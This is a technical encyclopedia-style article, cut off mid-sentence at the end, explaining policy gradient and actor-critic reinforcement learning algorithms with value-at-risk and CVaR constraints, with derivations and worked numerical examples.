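# Policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms with value-at-risk and CVaR constraints

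## Constraints on average cost and constraints on the worst outcomes

Policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms with value-at-risk and CVaR constraints are reinforcement learning methods that maximise average performance while limiting how badly the worst runs can go. Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program by trial and error. Most of its safety methods limit the average harm per run, but that average can be acceptable even if one run in ten is disastrous. A value-at-risk constraint caps the probability that the harm in a run exceeds a set amount, and a CVaR constraint caps the average harm over the worst few per cent of runs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for both.

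### Policies, rewards and costs

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in some state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might hold its position and those of people nearby, and the action might be a motor command. The agent receives a reward at each step, such as a point for each parcel delivered. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return, R, is the total reward in that episode.

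A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost alongside the reward. The robot might incur a cost of 1 at every step on which it comes too close to a person. The total over one episode is the episode cost, Z. A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, but would then have to find the right rate. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that this tuning may require too many resources and that a rate fixed in advance can produce an unsafe policy.

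Some authors discount costs, multiplying a cost incurred t steps into the episode by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues discount in their CVaR problem, with financial and marketing uses in mind. They don't discount in their chance-constrained problem, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s; θ), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. The policy and the environment both involve chance, so R and Z vary between episodes even when θ is fixed.

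Policy gradient methods improve θ by small steps in the direction that raises the expected return, J(θ) = E[R]. That direction is

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) gives the short derivation. The expected return is a sum over possible episodes of each one's probability times its return. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the whole sum is again an expectation, and the agent can estimate it by averaging over episodes it has run. The log-probability of an episode splits into terms for the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's choices. Only the policy's choices depend on θ, so the other terms vanish from the gradient and the agent needs no model of the environment.

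In REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, the agent runs an episode and then makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the return. The resulting gradient estimates are noisy, so researchers commonly subtract a baseline from the return. The baseline is a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that subtracting it reduces the variance of the estimates without changing their average.

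Actor-critic methods replace the observed return with a learned estimate. The critic is a function trained to predict the future reward that follows a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, which is updated in the direction indicated by the critic's predictions. They have separate parameters and updates, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that they may learn at different rates.

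### The mean-cost constraint

The standard safe reinforcement learning problem is to maximise expected reward E[R] subject to a limit β on expected cost, E[Z] ≤ β. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the most popular formulations, partly because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. Both are sums of per-step amounts, so a weighted combination of the two is another reward signal that ordinary algorithms can handle.

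The weighted combination comes from the Lagrangian, a device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

L(θ, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[Z] − β), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm adjusts θ to increase L and the multiplier λ to decrease it. While the mean cost is above β, the bracket is positive, so a larger λ lowers L. λ therefore rises, and the policy update gives more weight to reducing cost. Once the mean cost is below β, λ falls back towards zero.

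This expression depends on cost only through its mean. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call the objective risk-neutral. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a hypothetical example with a cost limit of 25. A policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. A policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode would produce the same Lagrangian penalty. Tetteh and Fleming also measured large tails in policies trained with standard algorithms.

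### Value-at-risk, chance constraints and CVaR

To constrain the tail, one first has to say where it begins. The confidence level α is the share of episodes outside the tail, so α = 0.9 makes the worst 10% the tail. Write F(z) for the probability that the episode cost is at most z. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the episode cost:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ α.

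A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the cost limit:

P(Z > β) ≤ 1 − α.

This is equivalent to VaR_α(Z) ≤ β, because both mean that F(β) ≥ α. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use "≥" instead of ">", which makes their version slightly stricter if an episode's cost can equal β exactly. Control theorists often use the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. It is the special case in which each visit to an unsafe state costs 1 and β is zero.

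Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which finance texts also call expected shortfall, is the average episode cost over the worst 1 − α share of episodes. In exact terms it is the average of all the quantiles above α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, with u running from α to 1.

A CVaR constraint requires this average to be at most β. "Percentile-risk constraint" covers both the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint.

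Suppose a policy has run for ten episodes, with costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12, and treat these as equally likely outcomes. Let α = 0.8 and β = 6. The mean cost is 3.3, so the mean-cost constraint holds. The VaR is 4, because eight episodes cost 4 or less and only seven cost 3 or less. The chance constraint also holds, because 20% of the episodes cost more than 6, which is the most it allows. The worst 20% of episodes cost 8 and 12, so the CVaR is their average, 10. This is more than β, so the CVaR constraint fails.

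Many papers, including *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), define CVaR more loosely as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. For the ten episodes, this definition gives 8, the average of 4, 8 and 12, because it includes the whole episode whose cost equals the VaR and so covers 30% of the data instead of 20%. The two definitions agree when the cost has zero probability of exactly equaling the VaR. Costs that count violations are whole numbers, so the difference can matter in practice.

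CVaR is never smaller than the mean or the VaR at the same level. A policy that meets a CVaR limit therefore also meets the chance constraint and the mean-cost constraint with the same β. The converse can fail, as the ten episodes show. VaR can be above or below the mean. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the VaR at α = 0.9 is 0 and the mean is 10. As α falls to 0, CVaR falls to the mean, and as α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst possible cost.

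### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR is awkward for a learning algorithm. It refers to the VaR, and the VaR moves every time the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on financial portfolios, found a way round this:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) }.

Here (Z − ν)⁺ is the excess of the cost over ν, or zero if there is none. The VaR variable ν can be any number, and nobody has to know the VaR beforehand. For the ten episodes, with 1 − α = 0.2, the expression in braces takes these values:

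| ν | Average excess over ν | Excess divided by 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

At ν = 3, for instance, the episodes with costs of 4, 8 and 12 exceed ν by 1, 5 and 9. These excesses sum to 15, or 1.5 per episode over all ten episodes, which gives 3 + 1.5/0.2 = 10.5. At ν = 4, the excesses are 4 and 8, which sum to 12, or 1.2 per episode. This gives 4 + 1.2/0.2 = 10, which is the CVaR.

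The minimum falls at the VaR because of the way the two terms trade off. Raise ν a little, and the first term grows by that amount, while the excess shrinks by the same amount in every episode that costs more than ν. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

1 − P(Z > ν) / (1 − α) = (F(ν) − α) / (1 − α).

The slope is negative when the share of episodes that cost ν or less is below α, and positive when it is above α. The minimum is therefore where F(ν) = α, which is the VaR. The expression is also convex in ν, so any local minimum a search finds is the global minimum. At the minimum, the second term is the average amount by which the costs of the tail episodes exceed the VaR, so adding the VaR gives the tail's average cost.

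In the table, every ν from 4 to 8 gives the minimum value of 10. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem, the minimisers form an interval whose left end is the VaR. An algorithm that follows the slope could therefore stop at ν = 6, which gives the right CVaR but the wrong VaR. If the cost has a continuous distribution, the interval is usually a single point. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 proof assumes a cost distribution without jumps, and they extended the theory to discrete distributions in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

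A poorly chosen ν can make the expression larger than the CVaR, but never smaller. So if some ν makes the expression at most β, the policy meets the CVaR constraint. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues could therefore replace the CVaR with the expression and search over θ and ν together, without solving for the quantile each time the policy changes.

### Why CVaR is usually preferred

VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the worst of the ten episodes cost 1,200 instead of 12, the VaR would stay at 4 while the CVaR would rise from 10 to 604. VaR can also have many local optima, which makes it hard to optimise, and the VaR of two combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, which never happens with CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe a hedged portfolio whose VaR at the 95% level was a gain of 205,927, although its average result in the worst 5% of cases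 was a loss of 1,183,040.

A chance constraint still makes sense where failure is all or nothing, as with a collision. CVaR also has a weakness, because its estimate uses only the few episodes in the tail. With 100 episodes and α = 0.99, it uses just one, and Tangri and Calliess warn that such estimates become unstable as the tail shrinks.

### Conflicting conventions in the literature

Papers in this field define α differently, so anyone comparing them has to check each definition. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) follows the convention above, in which the tail is the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) divides by α in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so α is the tail share. Tetteh and Fleming do the same, so their CVaR at 0.1 is the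 average of the worst 10%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) calls the tail share the "confidence level". McCarthy and colleagues use both conventions in one paper.

Other symbols also differ between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and α for the variable ν. In the chance constraint of Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, α is the cost limit and β is the permitted probability. Confusing these conventions can change whether a policy appears to meet its limit. If someone reads α = 0.8 as the tail share, they average the worst eight of the ten episodes and get 4.125, so the policy that failed the limit of 6 now passes.

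Papers also differ in whether they constrain the tail of the return or the tail of a separate safety cost. Some constrain the return and have no separate cost. Ying and colleagues require the average return over the worst 1 − α share of episodes to be at least β, so their β is a floor. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise defines a CVaR of rewards, but notes that a CVaR of an additional cost would be possible. A floor on the return protects against episodes in which the agent does its job badly. The warehouse robot could satisfy it by delivering every parcel on time and still hit someone in one episode out of ten, unless the reward already penalized collisions.

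## The trajectory-based Lagrangian algorithm

In 2010, Borkar and Jain studied learning under a CVaR constraint for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, write that Borkar and Jain only sketched an algorithm. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add that the algorithm works only if the cost of each step is separable.

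More general methods appeared in 2014. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived a formula for the gradient of CVaR with respect to the policy parameters, and used it to optimise CVaR alone, without a constraint. In *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, which first appeared in 2014, Prashanth (2018) minimised one expected cost while limiting the CVaR of another. Chow and Ghavamzadeh minimised the average of a single cost while limiting its CVaR. In the 2017 journal version, Chow and colleagues separated the objective from the safety cost and added chance constraints. Their basic algorithm is trajectory-based, meaning it runs a batch of complete episodes before each update.

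### The Lagrangian and its three gradients

Write H(θ, ν) for the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression:

H(θ, ν) = ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α).

The problem is to maximise E[R] over θ and ν subject to H(θ, ν) ≤ β. This is equivalent to limiting the CVaR, because H is never below the CVaR and equals it when ν is the VaR.

Chow and colleagues minimise an expected cost instead of maximising a return. Reversing the sign of the return puts the problem in their form:

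L(ν, θ, λ) = −E[R] + λ (H(θ, ν) − β), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm adjusts θ and ν to lower L, and λ to raise it. The goal is a saddle point, where no small change in θ or ν would lower L and no change in λ would raise it.

Because ν is a separate variable, H contains only an ordinary expectation, which a batch of episodes of any size estimates without bias. Putting the CVaR itself into the Lagrangian and estimating it afresh from each batch would give estimates that are too low on average. The CVaR of a sample is the minimum of the expression over ν on that sample, so it can't exceed the expression's value at the true VaR. That value equals the true CVaR on average, so the average of the minimum is at most the true CVaR and usually below it.

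The gradient with respect to ν follows from the slope of H:

∂L/∂ν = λ (1 − P(Z ≥ ν) / (1 − α)).

The algorithm therefore raises ν when the fraction of episodes with cost at least ν exceeds 1 − α, and lowers it when that fraction is below 1 − α.

The gradient with respect to θ follows from the same derivation as the ordinary policy gradient, with ν held fixed because it is a separate variable. Let g = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) be the gradient of an episode's log-probability. Then

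∇L(θ) = E[ g · ( −R + λ (Z − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) ) ].

The trajectory-based algorithm is REINFORCE with a modified return. It subtracts a penalty of λ(Z − ν)⁺/(1 − α) from each episode's return, where Z is the episode's total cost. The penalty is zero up to a cost of ν and then rises linearly. A mean-cost constraint would subtract λZ, which penalises every unit of cost equally. Because the excess over ν depends on the total for the whole episode, the penalty can't simply be split across steps, and the algorithm has to wait until the episode ends.

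The formula is also related to the CVaR gradient that Tamar, Glassner and Mannor found, which Prashanth quotes as the average of (Z − VaR) · g over the episodes whose cost is at least the VaR. If exactly a share 1 − α of episodes lie in that tail, setting ν to the VaR in the CVaR part of ∇L(θ) gives the same expression, multiplied by λ. Chow and Ghavamzadeh object that Tamar and co-authors covered only continuous cost distributions, used a biased estimate of the VaR and gave no convergence proof. Their own method learns the VaR along with the policy.

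The last gradient is the simplest, because L is linear in λ:

∂L/∂λ = H(θ, ν) − β.

It is the amount by which H exceeds the limit.

### The updates

At each iteration, the algorithm runs N episodes with the current policy and uses the same batch to estimate all three gradients. Let Rⱼ, Zⱼ and gⱼ be the return, cost and log-probability gradient of episode j. The updates are:

ν ← Γ_ν [ ν − η_ν · λ (1 − (share of episodes with Zⱼ ≥ ν) / (1 − α)) ]

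θ ← Γ_θ [ θ − η_θ · (1/N) Σⱼ gⱼ ( −Rⱼ + λ (Zⱼ − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) ) ]

λ ← Γ_λ [ λ + η_λ · ( ν + (1/N) Σⱼ (Zⱼ − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) − β ) ]

The right-hand sides all use the values from before the iteration. The η's are step sizes, and each Γ is a projection, which moves a value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted point.

The task determines the range for ν. If the cost of each step is at most D_max in absolute value and the discount factor is γ, the total discounted cost of an episode lies between −D_max/(1 − γ) and D_max/(1 − γ). The VaR must lie in the same range, so the projection of ν doesn't exclude the correct value. With D_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, the range is −100 to 100. The user must choose the permitted set for θ, which has to be bounded, closed and convex, such as a box that limits the size of every parameter. The projection of λ keeps it between zero and a cap,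 λ_max.

All three step sizes shrink during training, η_λ fastest and η_ν slowest, so ν changes fastest and λ slowest. Prashanth and Fu explain this choice by comparing it with nested loops. A standard procedure would fix λ, improve the policy until it stopped changing, adjust λ once, and repeat. The CVaR problem would need a third loop inside these to find the right ν for every policy. Running these nested loops would take an enormous number of episodes. Separating the timescales lets all three updates run together, because λ stays almost constant while the policy improves and the policy can be treated as already settled when λ is updated.

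The order matters because the θ update penalizes only cost above ν. In the earlier example, the ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12, and α = 0.8. If ν were stuck at 0, every unit of cost would carry the same penalty, and the algorithm would be enforcing a mean-cost constraint with a multiplier five times as large. If ν were stuck at 12, no episode's cost would exceed it, so the policy update would not depend on cost at all, even as λ kept rising. The fast ν update is meant to correct such errors before the policy changes much.

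λ has to change more slowly than θ so that the policy has time to respond to it. If λ changed faster, it would keep rising even though the policy was already improving, and could end up far too high.

### One iteration on ten episodes

Suppose the ten episodes are one batch, each with a return of 20, and that β = 6 and the current values of ν and λ are 3 and 1.

Four of the ten episodes cost at least 3, so the ν-gradient is 1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1. A descent step of size 0.1 raises ν from 3 to 3.1.

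For the policy update, each episode's excess over 3 is divided by 0.2 and multiplied by λ:

| Episode cost | Excess over ν | Tail weight | Return minus tail weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less (seven episodes) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 5 | 25 | −5 |
| 12 | 9 | 45 | −25 |

The update raises the probability of the actions in the seven low-cost episodes and, a little less strongly, of those in the episode that cost 4. It lowers the probability of the actions in the two worst episodes. The episode that cost 12 has nine times the tail weight of the one that cost 4, although it cost only three times as much. Seven of the ten episodes give no information about how to reduce the tail, so the method needs large batches.

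For the λ update, H at ν = 3 is 10.5, as in the earlier table, so the λ-gradient is 10.5 − 6 = 4.5. A step size of 0.001 would raise λ from 1 to 1.0045. The true CVaR of the batch is 10, so using ν = 3 overstates the violation by 0.5.

### Ties at the quantile

H has a kink at ν = 3 because one episode cost exactly 3. Its slope is −1 just to the left and −0.5 just to the right. The update gives a gradient of −1 because its "≥" includes that episode. Counting only the episodes that cost more than 3 would give −0.5. Any number from −1 to −0.5 is a valid subgradient, the usual substitute for a gradient at a kink. Both slopes are negative, so ν rises either way.

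One episode cost exactly 4, which is the VaR, so where ν stops depends on whether the algorithm counts that episode in the tail when ν = 4. If it does, the tail has three episodes and the gradient is 1 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.5. If it doesn't, the tail has two and the gradient is zero. Chow and colleagues use "≥", which includes the episode, so ν moves past the VaR into the range between 4 and 8, where the gradient is zero. If λ stayed at 1, the step size at 0.1 and the batch never changed, ν would climb from 3 to 4.05 and stop.

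Any ν in this interval gives the right CVaR, but the choice of ν affects the policy update. With λ = 1, the episodes that cost 8 and 12 have tail weights of 20 and 40 if ν is 4, but 0 and 20 if ν is 8.

### What happens when λ reaches zero

The ν-gradient is proportional to the multiplier λ, because ν enters the Lagrangian only through the constraint. A small λ therefore slows the updates to ν, and λ = 0 stops them. The multiplier reaches 0 whenever H stays below β for long enough. The policy update then depends only on the return, and ν stays fixed even if the VaR changes.

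The algorithm can still detect a violation of the CVaR limit when ν is frozen, because H is an upper bound on the CVaR at every ν. If the policy drifts until its CVaR exceeds β, H exceeds β too, so the λ-gradient is positive. Then λ rises and ν starts updating again. Sampling noise can make the estimate of H too low in a particular batch, but the estimate is correct on average at every ν.

An outdated ν can make an acceptable policy appear to violate the constraint. Suppose the limit is 11, and an early, cautious policy with almost no cost has left both ν and λ at 0. The policy then changes into the one that produced the ten episodes. Its CVaR is 10, within the limit, but H at ν = 0 is 16.5. λ therefore rises as if the limit were exceeded by 5.5, and for a while the algorithm gives up some return to reduce a tail that was already acceptable. However, ν begins to climb as soon as λ is positive.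 Once ν reaches 4, H is 10 and λ falls again.

If training ends with λ = 0, the value of ν shouldn't be reported as a VaR. The policy meets the CVaR limit if H is at most β, but its VaR has to be estimated from a fresh sample of episodes.

### The cap on λ

The projection that keeps λ from exceeding λ_max can create what Chow and colleagues call a spurious fixed point, where the algorithm seems to have converged but the constraint doesn't hold. Suppose each unit of reduction in CVaR lowers the return by at least 50 points, and λ_max is 10. Even at 10, λ is too small to make safer behaviour worthwhile, so the policy doesn't change. The constraint is still violated, so every update raises λ above 10, and the projection then returns it to 10.

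Their remedy is to double the cap λ_max and resume training if λ settles within a small tolerance of it. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the current ν, θ and λ. In the example, the cap would go from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80, which leaves λ enough room to pass 50. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 version has the same rule.

Chow and colleagues argue that the doubling must eventually end unless no policy can satisfy the constraint. Continued doubling is harder to interpret in practice. Their pseudocode checks only after λ has converged, and the user has to decide when that has happened. λ could also keep growing because θ is stuck in a region where no small change reduces the tail, even though a safe policy exists.

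### The chance-constrained version

For a chance constraint, the Lagrangian contains a probability in place of H:

L(θ, λ) = −E[R] + λ ( P(Z ≥ β) − (1 − α) ).

There is no ν in this version, because the threshold is β, which the designer has fixed, and not a quantile that moves with the policy. The algorithm only has to count how often the cost reaches it, so there are two updates on two timescales:

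θ ← Γ_θ [ θ − η_θ · (1/N) Σⱼ gⱼ ( −Rⱼ + λ · 1{Zⱼ ≥ β} ) ]

λ ← Γ_λ [ λ + η_λ · ( (share of episodes with Zⱼ ≥ β) − (1 − α) ) ]

The term 1{Zⱼ ≥ β} equals 1 if the episode's cost is at least β and 0 otherwise. In the batch of ten, with β = 6, it equals 1 for the two episodes with costs of 8 and 12. Their share of the batch is 0.2, which equals the constraint's limit, so the λ-gradient is zero. Under the CVaR constraint, the same batch gave a λ-gradient of 4.5.

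Both expensive episodes have the same penalty, λ. Reducing a cost from 12 to 7 doesn't change the penalty, but reducing one from 6 to 5.9 removes it entirely. If every episode the current policy produces costs more than β, the penalty is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so it doesn't indicate which actions would bring the cost closer to the threshold. The CVaR version would still penalize very bad episodes more than bad ones.

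The multiplier λ also has a different scale in the two problems, because it measures return per unit of tail cost in the CVaR problem and return per unit of probability in the chance-constrained problem. In the chance-constrained problem, if returns are 20, a penalty of λ = 1 leaves a high-cost episode with a modified return of 19, and the update lowers the probability of that episode's actions only once λ exceeds 20. A cap or step size that works for one problem may therefore not suit the other.

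### Prashanth's two algorithms

Prashanth solves the same CVaR-constrained problem but keeps the estimation of the tail separate from the Lagrangian. The first algorithm, PG-CVaR-SA, runs a single episode per iteration and maintains running estimates of both the VaR and the CVaR. The "SA" stands for stochastic approximation, a general method for solving equations from noisy measurements by taking ever smaller steps. With ν as the VaR estimate, ψ as the CVaR estimate and Z as the cost of the latest episode, the two estimates follow

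ν ← ν − η₁ ( 1 − 1{Z ≥ ν} / (1 − α) )

ψ ← ψ + η₂ ( ν + (Z − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) − ψ ).

At α = 0.8, an episode with a cost below ν lowers ν by η₁, and one with a cost of at least ν raises it by 4η₁. These changes balance when four in five episodes have costs below ν, which makes ν the VaR if the cost is continuous. The second line is a running average. With ν = 4, an episode with a cost of 2 contributes 4 to this average, one with a cost of 8 contributes 24, and one with a cost of 12 contributes 44. The average contribution over the ten episodes is 10, which is the CVaR.

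The policy update uses ν to identify the tail episodes, and the λ update uses ψ − β as its gradient. The four timescales, from fastest to slowest, are those of ν, ψ, θ and λ. Chow and colleagues need only three because they estimate H from each batch and let the small steps of λ average out the noise.

Prashanth's VaR update does not contain λ, so it keeps tracking the quantile when the constraint is slack. The algorithm lets users monitor both VaR and CVaR throughout training, but it has an additional step size to choose. The VaR estimate can also jump around at high confidence levels. At α = 0.99, a single episode in the tail moves it 99 times as far as one outside the tail.

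The second algorithm, PG-CVaR-mB, replaces the running estimates with averages over a mini-batch of episodes, and so needs only the two timescales of θ and λ. The batch has to grow during training because a constant size would leave a permanent bias in the CVaR estimate and the gradients. Prashanth suggests a size of C·n^δ at iteration n, where C and δ are positive constants. If C = 10 and δ = 0.5, iteration 10,000 uses 1,000 episodes, and training has used about 6.7 million episodes by then. Chow and colleagues can keep N constant because they carry ν over from one iteration to the next instead of estimating the quantile anew from each batch.

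The formulas are a safer basis for implementation than Prashanth's pseudocode, which departs from them in several places. The pseudocode omits the factor 1/(1 − α) from the CVaR gradient, which is fairly harmless because λ can settle at a higher value to compensate. More seriously, it multiplies an episode's log-probability gradient by an average cost over many episodes. The policy gradient formula requires that episode's own cost, and using the average makes the product close to zero in expectation. In the mini-batch version, the line labelled as the VaR estimate computes the average slope of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression instead of the point where that slope is zero.

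Both algorithms learn slowly when α is close to 1, because few episodes reach the tail. Prashanth therefore adds importance sampling, which draws high-cost episodes more often than they would naturally occur and reweights them to correct for this. The exact weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Prashanth uses the policy's action probabilities instead and leaves open whether the resulting algorithm converges.

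## Actor-critic versions that track the cost already incurred

The trajectory-based algorithm makes no updates until its episodes end, and its gradient estimates are noisy when episodes are long. Chow and colleagues therefore also developed actor-critic versions, which adjust the policy after every step. These versions need to know the cost incurred so far in the episode as well as the environment's state. Knowing that cost also makes better policies possible.

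### Why the best policy may depend on past cost

An example task has two steps. The first costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second, the agent can play safe, with no reward and no cost, or gamble, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average cost of the worst 25% of episodes must be at most 10, so α = 0.75 and β = 10. Rewards and costs are not discounted.

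| Policy | Chance of total cost 0 / 10 / 20 | CVaR | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Always gamble | 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.25 | 20 | 1 |
| Gamble only after a first cost of 0 | 0.25 / 0.75 / 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

The third policy meets the limit and earns 0.5 on average. If a policy gambles with probability q without observing the first cost, the total cost reaches 20 with probability q/4, and the CVaR is 10 + 10q. Any q above zero breaks the limit, so a policy that can't observe the first cost must never gamble and earns nothing.

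Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how much of the past an agent needs to remember. They minimised CVaR itself, with no separate reward. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, this means choosing a threshold ν and a policy that minimises the expected excess of cost over ν. Suppose the first step costs c and the rest of the episode costs Z′, discounted from the second step. Then

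c + γZ′ − ν = γ ( Z′ − (ν − c)/γ ).

After one step, the agent therefore faces the same kind of problem with a new threshold, (ν − c)/γ. The same is true at every later step, so an optimal policy needs only the environment's state and the current threshold, not the rest of the history.

Their policies are deterministic, and Chow and colleagues cite the result as though it also covered constrained problems. But a constraint can make a random policy necessary. If the limit in the example were 12, the best policy would also gamble 20% of the time after a first cost of 10, giving a CVaR of exactly 12 and an average reward of 0.6. No deterministic policy within the limit has as high an average reward. This isn't a problem for the algorithms, which already use random policies.

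The threshold also keeps the agent to its original plan. After a first cost of 10, an agent that applied the limit afresh to the remaining step would find that gambling has a CVaR of 10 and would gamble, breaking the limit for the whole episode. Bäuerle and Ott call this property of CVaR time-inconsistency and show that it disappears if the agent fixes the starting threshold and then updates it as costs arrive.

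Finding the right starting threshold takes the most computation in their method. They tested it on five rounds of betting with a win probability of 0.8 and a starting capital of 5. At α = 0.123, the optimal policy bets everything each time and ends with 0 or 160, while at α = 0.975 it never bets. The threshold could lie anywhere from 0 to 400, and evaluating each candidate meant solving a complete decision problem. The function to be minimised is also not convex in general, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is convex only while the cost distribution stays fixed, and the best policy changes with the threshold. Chow and colleagues avoid the exhaustive search by learning ν alongside the policy, but their method can settle at a local optimum.

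### The augmented state and its Bellman equation

From here on, x is the environment's state and s is the budget left, which is Bäuerle and Ott's moving threshold. The augmented state is the pair (x, s). At the start of an episode s equals ν, and after a step with cost c it becomes

s′ = (s − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget into the units of the next step, whose costs are discounted more. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 10, a cost of 1 leaves (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10. A budget of 10 thus allows a cost of 1 at every step forever, which is correct because the discounted total of those costs is 10.

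If the episode ends after T steps, the final budget is s_T = (ν − Z)/γᵀ, which is negative exactly when the episode cost Z exceeds ν. Chow and colleagues add a terminal cost of λ(−s_T)⁺/(1 − α). Discounting this by γᵀ gives λ(Z − ν)⁺/(1 − α), the same tail penalty that the trajectory-based algorithm subtracts from the return.

With reward counted as negative cost, the value of a policy satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

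V(x, s) = Σₐ π(a | x, s; θ) [ −r(x, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, (s − c(x, a))/γ) ]

V(end, s) = λ(−s)⁺ / (1 − α).

Here r and c are the reward and cost of a step, and P gives the transition probabilities. The value at the initial state x⁰ with budget ν contains everything in the Lagrangian that depends on the policy:

L(ν, θ, λ) = V(x⁰, ν) + λ(ν − β).

Once the state includes s, the tail penalty depends only on the final state, and standard actor-critic methods apply.

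### The critic and the updates of θ and λ

The critic estimates V(x, s) as a weighted sum of features, vᵀφ(x, s), where φ is a fixed list of functions of the augmented state and v holds the learned weights. After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's prediction before the step and a better-informed one after it:

δ = −r + γ vᵀφ(x′, s′) − vᵀφ(x, s).

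At the end of the episode, the terminal cost takes the place of −r. The critic and the policy then use the same error:

v ← v + η_v · δ · φ(x, s)

θ ← Γ_θ [ θ − (η_θ / (1 − γ)) · δ · ∇ log π(a | x, s; θ) ].

A positive δ means the step turned out worse than the critic predicted, so the update makes the action less likely. The critic learns on the fastest of four timescales, followed by ν, θ and λ.

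In the two-step example, take ν = 10 and λ = 0.1, and suppose that the policy currently gambles half the time at the second step. Ending with s = −10 incurs a terminal cost of 0.1 × 10/0.25 = 4. If the critic's predictions are accurate, the average errors at the second step are:

| Budget left | Predicted value | δ after gambling | δ after playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (first cost was 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
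| 0 (first cost was 10) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The updates make gambling more likely when the budget is intact and less likely when it is gone. A critic without access to s would average the two rows and get an error of zero for both actions, so the updates would not change the policy on average.

The penalty still arrives only at the end of an episode, so the critic has to propagate it back to earlier decisions. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this sparsity as a practical difficulty of the augmented approach and notes that practitioners often resort to capping rewards or to a special training schedule for the risk level.

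The λ-gradient is still H(θ, ν) − β, which Chow and colleagues estimate from a single step as

ν − β + 1{x = end} · (−s)⁺ / ((1 − α)(1 − γ)).

This estimate equals ν − β until the episode ends, because only the final budget shows whether there was any excess.

### Two ways to update ν

ν enters the value function as the starting budget, so the gradient is

∂L/∂ν = λ + ∂V(x⁰, ν)/∂ν.

The fully incremental algorithm estimates the last term by simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that measures a slope by nudging the input. It asks the critic for the value of two slightly different starting budgets:

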